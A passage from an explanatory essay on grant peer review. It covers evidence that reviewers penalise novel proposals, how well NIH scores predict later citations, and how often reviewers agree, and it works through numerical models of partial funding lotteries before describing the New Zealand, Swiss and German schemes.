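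Low scores had more influence than high ones. Negative information affected reviewers' decisions more than positive information of similar size, according to an account of the results quoted on Roberto's management blog. Reviewers who could influence one another focused more on a proposal's weaknesses than its strengths, as if they feared funding a failure more than missing a success. Suppose one reviewer gives a 5 and another gives a 2. If the first drops by a point after seeing the 2, and the second rises by only half a point after seeing the 5, their average falls from 3.5 to 3.25.

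The effect would lower the score of any proposal on which reviewers disagree, whether or not it is novel. It would hurt novel proposals more than others only if reviewers disagreed about them more, and Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of that. Lane and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect panels that share scores to make cautious decisions, but they don't show that this caution hurts novel proposals in particular.

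### Novel applicants in Switzerland and the European Union

Most other grant studies score the novelty of applicants' past papers instead of their proposals, so a penalty in those studies means that applicants with unusual records did worse, whatever they proposed.

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) studied all 255 applications submitted between 2008 and 2012 to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for teams attempting breakthrough research. It counted a scientist as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair within five years. Unlike the medical school reviewers, the Swiss reviewers knew who the applicants were and judged their records as well as their plans.

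Applications led by a novel scientist received grades 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded, after controls for publications, citations, funding history and other features of the team. The standard error on the grade difference was 0.35, so it is barely statistically significant at the 5% level. It is also based on few cases. Judging by the published shares, novel scientists led about 35 applications, of which about ten (29%) were funded, compared with 47% of other applications. Teams with only a few novel members faced no measurable penalty. The penalty was clearest for teams in which more than two thirds of the applicants were novel.

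The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, offers a much larger sample. It was set up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research and told its panels not to avoid risk. Veugelers and colleagues analysed about 8,700 applications made between 2007 and 2013. About 14% of applicants had published a paper in the five years before applying that ranked in the most novel 1% of its field.

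In the raw figures, these applicants had about the same overall success rate as others. A penalty appeared once the researchers controlled for the number of papers each applicant had published, along with field, country, year, gender and career stage. Prolific researchers have more chances to produce at least one very novel paper, and ERC panels favour long publication lists, so the raw comparison hides any penalty. The adjusted estimate was −0.19 in a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. That would lower a 10% chance of success, which is close to the ERC average, to about 7%. A highly cited paper would raise the same 10% chance to about 20%.

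Even among applicants with a top-cited paper, those who also had a very novel one were less likely to win. They were penalised in the first stage, when panels read a short proposal and a CV, but not significantly in the second, when panels read the full proposal and outside reviews. Among applicants without a top-cited paper, the novelty penalty was significant only in the second stage, so fuller information did not reliably help novel researchers. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants than for senior ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), adds that it was also larger for applicants outside the top host institutions.

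The published paper provoked a public argument. *Funder has not lived up to its aim*, an article in the European research policy outlet Science|Business, says the analysis describes panels so overloaded with proposals that they take shortcuts. A reply on the same site, *Novel ideas, bold bets*, defended the panels by pointing to the many highly cited papers and international prizes of ERC grantees. That record shows that the ERC picks strong scientists, but not whether its panels penalise novelty, because a panel that favoured well-cited people and penalised those with novel ideas would produce the same record. Veugelers and colleagues quote one panel member who told applicants not to be "fooled" by the ERC's talk of high risk and to remember feasibility.

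Veugelers and colleagues also review several smaller bodies of evidence. At Britain's engineering research council, new and diverse teams, which are the most likely to do novel work, were less likely to win funding. Among more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council, those spanning more distant fields were less likely to succeed, though crossing fields is not the same as being novel. In a French programme for new research areas, scientists with a record of novel work applied more often but did not win more often. A study of Japanese grants found that competitive funding selected novel ideas more readily from senior researchers and men than from junior researchers and women.

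The adjusted figure measures whether reviewers penalize novel applicants relative to otherwise similar ones, while the raw figure measures how many novel applicants win grants. At the ERC the raw gap was small, so removing the penalty would have less effect on a funder's impression that it already supports plenty of novel researchers than on which of them win grants.

### Journals reward novelty

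The main evidence against a general bias against novelty comes from scientific publishing. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The sample was more than 20,500 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and nearly 7,000 submitted to journals of the Institute of Physics (Gaskell, *Study Finds No Publishing Bias Against Novel Research*). They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its combinations of cited journals were. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when compared with less novel ones that reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about.

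The preference for novel manuscripts seems to have come mostly from editors. An earlier version of the paper, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021), also called *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, reports that reviewers at the top journal neither favoured nor opposed novel manuscripts, while its editors strongly favoured them, even among papers of similar quality. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). Boudreau and colleagues found the same for grant proposals.

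Other journal evidence is less favourable. *Bias against novelty in science*, which introduced the novelty score used in the ERC study, found that novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors, a measure of how often a journal is cited. The impact factor was 18% lower for highly novel papers, according to Social Science Space. *Higher novelty, longer handling process* (2022), an Information Matters essay based on a study of 700,000 publications, links novelty with slower handling.

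These findings can all be true. The researchers who found lower impact factors looked only at published papers, so they could not tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or the authors had never sent them there. Teplitskiy and colleagues saw the submissions, but only at 49 journals. The studies also measured novelty differently, and a rare combination of cited journals is less of a departure than a combination nobody has cited before.

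| Study | What reviewers judged | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Grant proposals at a US medical school | Most novel against least novel, 689 scores | 2.67 points lower out of 10 with controls; 0.25 lower without |
| Lane and colleagues | Grant proposals at a US university | Reviewers who saw higher or lower scores, 761 pairs | Lower scores had more influence |
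| Ayoubi and colleagues | Swiss team grants | Novel against other lead applicants, 255 applications | 0.70 points lower out of 6 |
| Veugelers and colleagues | ERC grants | Applicants with and without a very novel paper, about 8,700 applications | A 10% chance falls to about 7% |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Manuscripts at 49 journals | More against less novel manuscripts | More novel ones more likely to be accepted |

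One reason for the difference may be that journals judge finished work, so an editor can see whether a strange idea produced a result, while a grant reviewer has to guess. Journal editors also make their own decisions and can favour a novel paper when the reviewers are indifferent, whereas most grant panels rank proposals by score. It is also possible that both groups like moderate novelty. The University of Michigan release describes the manuscripts that did well as novel but "well situated in the existing literature", and the medical school reviewers gave higher scores to moderately novel proposals than to the least novel ones. Journals would then see few of the ideas that grant reviewers penalise most, because unfunded projects seldom become manuscripts.

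## Whether marking novel proposals down is a mistake

A low score for a novel proposal is a mistake only if the research would have been worth more than the score implies. Novel papers are more likely than others to become very highly cited in the long run, but their results vary more and they take longer to be recognized. Review scores weakly predict later citations, and they are little help in predicting the results of individual grants near the funding line. These findings don't settle the question, because nobody knows what rejected proposals would have produced. The answer also depends on the funder's goals, since reviewers can be right that a novel project will be worth less on average, and a funder looking for breakthroughs may still be right to fund it.

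### What becomes of novel papers

*Bias against novelty in science*, by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. It counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Citations to novel papers varied more than citations to other papers, and in the long run novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1%. In the short run they were less likely to be top cited, because other researchers were slow to take them up.

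The delay can mislead a funder checking its own results. Suppose the biologist wins a three-year grant and publishes in the final year. If the funder evaluates the scheme two years later, it will probably rate a conventional project above hers, even if hers turns out to matter more. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan warn that funding decisions based on short-term citations and journal impact factors may therefore be biased against novel research.

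The result is harder to apply to proposals, because a novel project that fails may never produce a paper. A study of published papers therefore misses some of the failures a grant reviewer has to worry about. The measure is also doubtful, since Bornmann and colleagues found that it mostly failed to match experts' labels for new findings. Random mislabelling would usually hide a difference between novel and ordinary papers rather than create one. But a paper that cites two distant fields may get some of its extra citations by reaching readers in both.

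### When a lower average is the better choice

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects. The safe one always produces results worth 5 units. The novel one has a 15% chance of a breakthrough worth 20 and otherwise produces nothing, so it is worth 3 on average. Reviewers who score projects by their average worth would give the safe project 5 and the novel project 3, and this two-point penalty would accurately forecast the difference in their average worth.

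With ten grants to award, the funder's options look like this:

| Grants awarded | Expected total value | Chance of at least one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 safe | 50 | 0% |
| 5 safe, 5 novel | 40 | 56% |
| 10 novel | 30 | 80% |

A funder that wants the largest total value should fund only safe projects, but one that cares mainly about its best result should fund novel ones, even though each is worth less on average. The best of ten novel projects is worth about 16 on average, compared with 5 for the best of ten safe ones. In this example the reviewers are right about every project, so any mistake would be the funder's, for ranking projects by their average value.

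The argument fails if the projects are likely to fail together. If all ten novel projects depend on the same unproven technique, the chance of a breakthrough stays at 15% however many the funder supports. It also fails for a funder with only one grant to give, because a novel project is worth 3 on average and a safe one is worth 5. Safe projects are still the better choice when the total benefit matters rather than the best single result, as with ten trials that each help a different group of patients.

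High variance also helps only if the good outcomes are very good. A project equally likely to produce 0 or 6 is risky and averages only 3, and even its success is barely better than the safe project. Poorly planned research can be risky in this way, and a funder that rewarded risk for its own sake would pay for a lot of it.

The choice depends heavily on the chance of a breakthrough, which reviewers are least able to estimate. At 25%, the novel project is worth 5 on average, and the funder gives up nothing by choosing it. At 5%, ten novel projects are worth 10 in total on average and have only a 40% chance of producing at least one breakthrough. Reviewers who can't distinguish a 5% chance from a 25% chance don't know which of these cases applies.

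Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, studied 227 biomedical grants reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences between 1999 and 2006, with a median of ten reviewers per application. They counted citations to the resulting papers, adjusted for field and year of publication. Grants that divided reviewers had neither more citations nor more variable citation counts. This does not support the hope of some reformers that disagreement will identify projects that could have unusually high impact. Grants with better average scores earned more citations, and those with the best scores earned about twice the average for their field.

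The proposals that matter most to this argument are those with one enthusiastic reviewer and several lukewarm ones. The sample would have included few of them, because only 11% of applications won funding. Among funded proposals, disagreement usually meant that one reviewer had given a poor score to a proposal the others liked. Barnett and colleagues therefore showed that one poor score among good ones does not signal a breakthrough, but they could not test whether one high score among lukewarm ones does.

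### What NIH scores predict

The largest body of evidence on whether scores predict results comes from NIH. Its review panels give each application a percentile score. A score of 10 means only about 10% of the applications the panel reviewed scored better.

An analysis published in 2015 covered 137,215 research grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that a score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The scores must therefore have contained some information that the applicants' CVs did not.

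The link was strongest among the best scores. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than grants with scores near 10, and an average grant produced only that many such papers in total. The difference almost disappeared between scores of 20 and 30. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea that reviewers fail to reward risky projects that could be highly influential. But they had studied only funded applications, and they acknowledged that they could not directly check whether NIH was rejecting others with high potential.

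Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data to see whether scores could separate the proposals that NIH has to choose between. Many of the original grants had scores that would no longer win funding, so they kept only the 102,740 with a score of 20 or better. Each percentile point worse was still associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, but scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations (a correlation of about 0.09).

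They also tested how well scores could separate grants with above-median citations from the rest. In a random pair with one grant from each group, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

Fang and colleagues conclude that scores cannot distinguish between grants from about the 3rd to the 20th percentile, because neighbouring groups in that range did not differ significantly. But with roughly 5,000 grants at each percentile, and individual grants differing by about 600 citations, their test would usually miss a real gap of ten citations between neighbouring percentiles. Many such gaps could add up to a large difference between the 3rd percentile and the 20th. The original analysis ran a similar check on grants with scores of 15 or better,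 adjusting for field, year and the applicant's record, and found that each additional point was associated with about 2.9% fewer citations.

### Why both NIH results can be right

The two analyses address different questions. In the estimate from the top-ranked grants, a difference of ten percentile points corresponds to about 96 citations on average. That adds up to a lot across thousands of grants, so a funder that ignored scores altogether would end up with fewer citations. But it is small next to the 600 or so citations by which individual grants differ, so scores give a reviewer little help in choosing between two good proposals.

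Range restriction also weakens the link. When a study includes only a narrow band of scores, other influences on the outcome swamp the effect of the score. Height helps basketball players, for example, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it says much less about who is better. Under standard assumptions, including a straight-line relationship, the correlation in the narrow band is

$$r_{\text{band}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

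where $r$ is the correlation across all applications and $u$ is the spread of scores in the band divided by their spread across all applications. Percentile scores for all applications run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. Among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, it was about 5.6, so $u$ is about 0.2. If the correlation across all applications were 0.4, the formula gives 0.09 for the top fifth, which is what they found.

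The same calculation for all the funded grants, whose scores had a standard deviation of about ten, implies a correlation of about 0.26 across all applications. In the NIH data, scores therefore probably correlate with later citations at roughly 0.25 to 0.4 across all applications, and at about 0.1 within the top fifth. These figures are rough because the relationship isn't a straight line, and because the range for all applications depends on outcomes that nobody has observed, since NIH did not fund most of the applicants.

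The correlation between review scores and quality could be higher than estimated, because citations are a noisy measure of quality. It could also be lower, because newer papers collected more citations while NIH became more selective over the decades. Newer grants would then have both better scores and more citations for reasons unrelated to reviewers' judgment. Fang and colleagues raise this point but could not adjust for the year of award. In the original analysis, adjusting for field, year and the applicant's record reduced the estimated effect of scores on citations by about a fifth. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that prestige might explain why the very best scores go with more citations, since well-known scientists attract both.

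Fang and colleagues cite two smaller studies, each of a single NIH institute, that found no correlation between review scores and later output. One covered just over 400 grants and the other 1,492. The first was too small to detect a correlation of 0.09 reliably, but the second was probably large enough, so the true correlation near the funding line may be even lower.

### How much reviewers agree

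Reviewers who disagree about a proposal cannot all be predicting its results well. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

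Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it did not bring separate panels into agreement. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), a presentation on the same project, Carnes and Pier measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them, so a different panel would probably have reached a different conclusion about the same application.

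Range restriction affects these results too. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the mock review used only top-quality proposals. Using complete sets of applications to NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, they showed that a study limited to the best proposals is likely to find no agreement even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. Consistent with this, reviewers seem better at recognising what to reject than at choosing among the rest. In an earlier study, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest.

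Reviewer agreement falls short even without that restriction. The most recent large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

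The gain from adding reviewers follows a simple formula. If one review has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.25, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.50, and reaching 0.75 takes nine reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the four funders they studied would need between eight and about 14 reviewers per application, which few funders could manage under panel review. They also found that subject experts disagreed with one another slightly more than other reviewers did.

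High agreement among reviewers can also come with low reliability. At one of the four funders, reviewers' scores for the same application were the closest together, yet reliability was the lowest, because different applications also got similar scores. This may help explain an apparent exception, the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers there, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If most proposals get high marks, reviewers can agree closely and still be unable to rank them.

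*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low reliability in reviewers' scores limits how closely any other measure can agree with them. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, so scores with a reliability of 0.50 can have a correlation of at most 0.71 with later results. The NIH estimate of 0.25 to 0.4 is well below that. Adding reviewers would therefore improve predictions somewhat, but much of the difficulty is that nobody can foresee how research will turn out.

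### Whether the novelty penalty is an error

Unreliable scores do not show that reviewers are wrong about novelty. Random error raises the scores of some novel proposals and lowers others, whereas a novelty penalty lowers them all. In the medical school experiment, reviewers disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the rest, so the lower scores for novel proposals look like a shared judgment. Averaging more reviewers' scores would measure that judgment more precisely without changing it.

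Review scores can also be informative overall and still underrate one kind of proposal. Conall Boyle worried that school tests underrate unusual minds in the same way. The NIH results don't rule this out for novel proposals, because neither analysis measured how novel the grants were.

A funder could check for this mistake by comparing grants with the same score. If the more novel ones consistently did better, reviewers had been holding them to a higher standard, and the funder should have accepted more of them. The funder should compare grants close to the funding line, where the decision could have gone either way. It should also wait long enough for novel papers to gain recognition, and compare the best results as well as the average.

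Even that comparison would leave out the proposals that reviewers marked down too far to be funded. To learn about those, a funder would have to support some of them despite their scores and track the results. Until a funder does, the claim that reviewers undervalue the most novel proposals is plausible but unproven. The case for funding more such proposals depends mainly on how much the funder values a rare large success.

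## What a lottery can change, worked through with numbers

If reviewers underrate novel proposals, a funder that wants more of them has to set the scores aside at some point, and a partial lottery is one way to do that. The lottery gives every proposal in the fundable pool the same chance, so it removes any penalty reviewers would have applied when ranking that pool. It can't help proposals that a penalty has already kept out of the pool. In the imaginary call below, novel projects make up 20% of applications. A lottery raises their share of the grants from 8.5% to 11.3%, but lowers the average quality of the grants.

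### The expected-share rule

Suppose a fundable pool contains $M$ proposals, $K$ of them novel, and the funder draws $n$ winners. Each proposal wins with probability $n/M$, so the expected number of novel winners is

$$K \times \frac{n}{M}$$

Dividing by the $n$ grants gives $K/M$, the novel proposals' share of the pool. In the biologist's call, 50 fundable proposals entered a draw for 20 grants. If five of the 50 were novel, two of the 20 winners would be novel on average, so novel proposals would make up 10% of both the pool and the winners. A bigger budget would fund more novel projects without changing their average share.

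According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, an Austrian programme that screens proposals and then draws lots appears to have produced a portfolio closer to its aim of supporting unconventional ideas. The draw could have contributed to this only if a panel ranking the same pool would have picked fewer unconventional proposals. Otherwise the result came from who applied or how reviewers screened the proposals.

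### An imaginary call with 200 proposals

Of the 200 proposals in this imaginary call, 40 are novel. Scores for the 160 conventional ones follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novel proposals are just as good, but reviewers take 0.5 off each of their scores. The 0.5 penalty is a guess that lies between the two estimates from the medical school experiment, about 0.1 standard deviations without controls and 1 with them.

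Under panel review the funding line falls at 1.282. One conventional proposal in ten scores above it, which makes 16. A novel proposal has to deserve 1.782 to get there, and only 3.7% do, or 1.5 of the 40. Novel projects therefore receive 8.5% of 17.5 grants. (The fractions are averages over many such calls.)

Suppose the funder sets a screen at 0.524 and draws 17.5 winners from the proposals above it. The pool contains 48 conventional proposals and 6.1 novel ones, each with a 32% chance of winning. On average, novel projects win about two grants, or 11.3% of the total. Without the penalty they would win 20% under either rule, so the lottery closes about a quarter of the gap the penalty creates.

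The lottery narrows the gap only because a fixed penalty reduces novel proposals' relative chances more at a higher bar. Conventional proposals are 2.7 times as likely as novel ones to clear the funding line, but only about twice as likely to clear the screen. A panel ranking the proposals that clear the screen would fund 33% of the conventional ones and 24% of the novel ones. The lottery gives both groups the same odds, but novel proposals that fail the screen still get nothing.

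A gain of half a novel grant per call is also very hard to detect. About one draw in twelve would produce no novel winner. A funder counting winners would need about 1,850 grants under each rule, or more than 100 calls of this size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the novel share from 8.5% to 11.3% at the 5% significance level. It would learn much faster by recording which proposals pass the screen, where the gap between 15% of novel proposals and 30% of conventional ones would probably show up within two calls.

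### What the draw costs

A draw picks weaker proposals on average, by an amount that depends on how well scores track quality. Selection intensity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average score of the chosen proposals and the average of all proposals. For a funder that takes the top fraction $p$ of a normal distribution, it is

$$i = \frac{\varphi(t)}{p}$$

where $t$ is the cut-off score and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. The top 10% of conventional proposals have an intensity of 1.75 and the top 30% have 1.16. Drawing at random from the top 30% leaves the expected intensity at 1.16.

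If scores correlate at $r$ with true quality, and the relationship is a straight line, the average quality of the chosen proposals is $r$ times the intensity. The lottery therefore lowers the average quality of conventional grants by

$$r\,(1.75 - 1.16) \approx 0.6\,r$$

standard deviations. With $r$ at 0.1 the fall is 0.06, which almost nobody would notice. With $r$ at 0.3 it is 0.18, and the average conventional grant drops from about the 70th percentile of true quality to the 64th. The higher figure is probably the more realistic one, since the NIH data imply a correlation of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 across all applications. NIH scores also separated grants best at the very top, and if that is true elsewhere, a draw costs more than the straight line suggests.

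This loss of quality applies to all 17.5 grants, and in return the funder gets half an extra novel grant. With $r$ at 0.3, the whole portfolio loses about three standard deviations of quality. To justify the lottery on novelty alone, each extra novel project would have to be worth about six standard deviations more than its ordinary quality. With $r$ at 0.1, it would have to be worth about two more. Both thresholds are high, though a funder looking for rare breakthroughs might accept them.

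There is little empirical evidence on how much quality a lottery sacrifices. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a computer science conference rejected, many of which appeared elsewhere and were cited. At all four budgets tested, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average review scores yielded better two-year citation records than choosing by lottery. But the lottery drew from all the rejected papers without screening them first, and reviewers were judging finished work, so the result probably overstates how much quality a screened lottery of proposals would sacrifice.

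Wang also describes a contrary case, in which extra money from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act let one NIH institute fund 165 grants that ranked below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants above the cutoff. However, staff did not choose the 165 at random, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the groups were equal.

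This calculation leaves out some benefits of a lottery. A lottery saves applicants time, which Gross and Bergstrom weigh against the lower average value of the funded projects in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018). They cite a survey in which university faculty spent 19% of their research time preparing proposals. The calculation also covers only one round, while the lottery's advantage in Avin's simulation, *Centralized funding and epistemic exploration* (2017), built up over decades.

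### Looser screens and outright awards

A funder can choose a different point on the same trade-off by changing the screen or exempting the best proposals from the draw. The table holds the number of grants at 17.5, and its last two columns show the fall in the average quality of conventional grants, in standard deviations.

| Selection rule | Novel share of grants | Novel grants | Cost if $r$ = 0.1 | Cost if $r$ = 0.3 |
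|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores win | 8.5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half outright, half by draw, screen at 0.524 | 9.7% | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Draw, screen passes 30% of conventional proposals | 11.3% | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Draw, screen passes 50% | 13.4% | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Draw, screen passes 70% | 15.4% | 2.7 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Draw from all applications | 20% | 3.5 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Even if the screen lets through 70% of conventional proposals, novel ones would make up well under 20% of the funded portfolio. Each applicant in that draw would have about a 13% chance of funding, so the funder would reject a lot of good work to make the portfolio slightly more novel.

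Awarding half the grants outright gives up more than half of the gain in novelty and avoids a little over 60% of the loss that comes with it. Feliciani and colleagues also found that results depend on the share of awards left to chance. They simulated calls with 100 proposals and panels biased for or against some irrelevant trait. When chance decided 10% of the awards, the results resembled ordinary panel review, including its bias. At 90%, they resembled a draw from the whole pool, with much less bias and a weaker link to merit. Feliciani and colleagues found no published work that justified or evaluated the share that funders leave to chance.

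A draw confined to proposals near the funding line, like the Swiss one described in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), does even less. Before the draw, the penalty has already lowered the score of every novel proposal, including those in the tie. The draw only prevents the panel from applying the penalty again when it discusses the tied proposals. In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, tie-breaking lotteries and panel review had nearly identical levels of bias.

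### Where reviewers apply the penalty

So far, reviewers have penalised novelty both at the screen and when ranking the proposals that pass it. They might instead accept an unusual project as fundable but hesitate to rank it first, or reject strange proposals at a quick first reading and judge the rest fairly. These two cases give very different results, even with the same penalty of 0.5 and the same screen at 0.524.

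| Where reviewers take off 0.5 | Novel share if top scores win | Novel share under a draw |
|---|---|---|
| At the screen and in the ranking | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Only when ranking the pool | 8.5% | 20% |
| Only at the screen | 20% | 11.3% |

A lottery removes the whole penalty on novel proposals if the penalty applies only in the ranking, but it makes matters worse if the penalty applies only at the screen. The few novel proposals that survive a harsh screen are unusually good, so a fair ranking would put them near the top, while a lottery gives them the same chance as every other proposal in the pool. A funder can't tell from its list of winners which case it is in, because novel proposals make up 8.5% of the winners under panel review in both.

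The European Research Council is one of the few funders with evidence on both stages. Veugelers and colleagues expected the first step to be harsher on novel applicants, because panels skim a large number of CVs, but the estimated penalties (−0.155 at the first step and −0.122 at the second) did not differ significantly. An applicant with a 20% chance of clearing the first step and a 50% chance at the second has a 10% chance overall. On these estimates, a novel record would lower the two chances to about 16% and 45%, or 7.2% overall. Replacing the second step with a draw would raise that to 8%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. For applicants with a top-cited paper, the penalty was clear only in the first step, and in that case a draw could do harm.

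### Ways around the screen

Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, objects to partial lotteries for this reason and adds that an expert reviewing a large pile of proposals has no time to work out why one looks wrong. He would send much more public research money directly to universities and distribute the rest by lottery without expert screening. In the imaginary call, an unscreened draw raises the share of novel projects to 20%, but it lowers quality three times as much as the screened draw does.

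A weighted lottery of the kind Shaw considers could reach the same share with less loss of quality. If each novel proposal in the pool had about twice the chance of a conventional one (57% against 29%), novel projects would win 20% of the grants. But a funder that can identify novel proposals reliably enough to weight them doesn't need a lottery. It could add the 0.5 penalty back to their scores and fund the highest-scoring proposals, which would also give novel projects 20% of the grants and wouldn't lower quality if the penalty was a mistake.

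Brezis (2007), in *Focal randomisation*, proposes something close to a reserved place. In her numerical example, a funder can support four of ten projects. Seven are "innovations", which reviewers value correctly, and three are "inventions", which they undervalue. The reviewers choose the four best innovations, worth 705 in total. Brezis instead funds the best three innovations and picks one of the inventions by lottery, for an expected total of 737. The total would be 870 if the funder knew every project's true value.

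The improvement comes entirely from one invention worth 310, which reviewers had valued at 30. If it were worth 200, the average invention would be worth 140, less than the 145 of the innovation it displaces, and the lottery would do worse than the reviewers' ranking. The example also assumes that reviewers can recognise an invention even though they can't value it. For the more realistic case in which reviewers differ, Brezis would use the lottery only for proposals they disagree about. This protects novel proposals only if reviewers disagree about them, which they did not in the medical school experiment.

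### Applicants, instructions and anonymity

Lottery schemes usually change more than the selection rule, and the other changes can matter more. Suppose announcing a lottery attracted 20 extra novel proposals to the imaginary call, for a total of 60. Novel projects would then win about 12% of the grants even if the funder still chose by top scores, slightly more than they would win in a draw with the original applicants. If the funder also used a draw, they would win about 16%.

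Researchers may not respond in this way, whatever a scheme's stated aims. Veugelers and colleagues report that researchers inclined towards novel work were more likely to apply to the Swiss SINERGIA programme. Yet among publications by applicants to the European Research Council, which advertised for high-risk projects, 1.01% ranked in the most novel 1% of their field, almost exactly the world average. A lottery may also bring in different people but not different ideas. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a 2023 British Academy announcement that its trial had led to "greater diversity of awardees and institutions", which suggests wider access but doesn't measure novelty.

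Funders can also change what they ask of reviewers. According to a defence of the European Research Council published by Science|Business, the council removed feasibility from the first step of its evaluation because the criterion was counterproductive for selecting high-risk projects. If new instructions halved the penalty in the imaginary call to 0.25, novel projects would win 13.6% of the grants without a lottery, and average quality would not suffer. Adding a lottery would raise their share to 15.5%. A funder that introduces both at once can't tell from the winners which one caused the change.

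Anonymity can help when reviewers are penalising a person's record instead of the idea. In an experiment cited by Brezis, Peters and Ceci resubmitted published papers with the names and affiliations changed, and found that both affected acceptance. At the European Research Council, the preference for highly cited applicants was significantly stronger in the first step of review. Hiding the CV would remove that advantage, along with any suspicion of an odd publication list. But it would not remove a dislike of the proposal itself. Reviewers in the medical school experiment did not know who the applicants were, and the estimated penalty with controls was still large.

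## What the lotteries in New Zealand, Switzerland and Germany have shown

New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Swiss National Science Foundation and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have each run a partial lottery and evaluated it. The people involved mostly accepted the draws, and in Germany the drawn projects were as likely to lead to publications as the ones the jury chose. But none of the evaluations compared the novelty of projects chosen by lot with that of projects a panel would have chosen. The only randomised trial, in New Zealand, tested whether winning a grant changes how much researchers publish, not whether a lottery picks better or more novel projects than a panel does.

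The three schemes leave very different amounts to chance.

| | New Zealand | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Explorer Grants | Postdoc.Mobility fellowships | "Experiment!" |
| Years with a draw | From 2013 | From 2019 | 2017 to 2020 |
| Typical award | NZ$150,000 for up to two years | About 100,000 francs for one to two years | Up to €120,000 for up to 18 months |
| What enters the draw | Every proposal that reviewers call transformative and viable | Proposals too close to the funding line to separate | Every proposal the jury finds fundable |
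| Grants decided by chance | All | Very few | Just under half |

### New Zealand: every fundable proposal enters the draw

The Health Research Council is New Zealand's main public funder of health research. In 2012 and 2013 it wanted a scheme for ideas that might transform a field but were too unpredictable, or had too little supporting data, to win its other grants. According to Bendiscioli and colleagues, staff expected reviewers to struggle to score such projects against one another, so the council asked them for a simpler judgment than a score.

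Applicants describe their idea in up to six pages without naming themselves or their institution. Three members of a committee of about 12 read each proposal and decide whether it is potentially transformative and whether it is viable. They don't score or rank the proposals. A proposal enters the fundable pool if all three call it transformative and at least two call it viable. When opinions differ, the committee can discuss the proposal and admit it by majority. Staff then use a spreadsheet to give each proposal in the pool a random number, and fund the proposals in ascending order until the money runs out.

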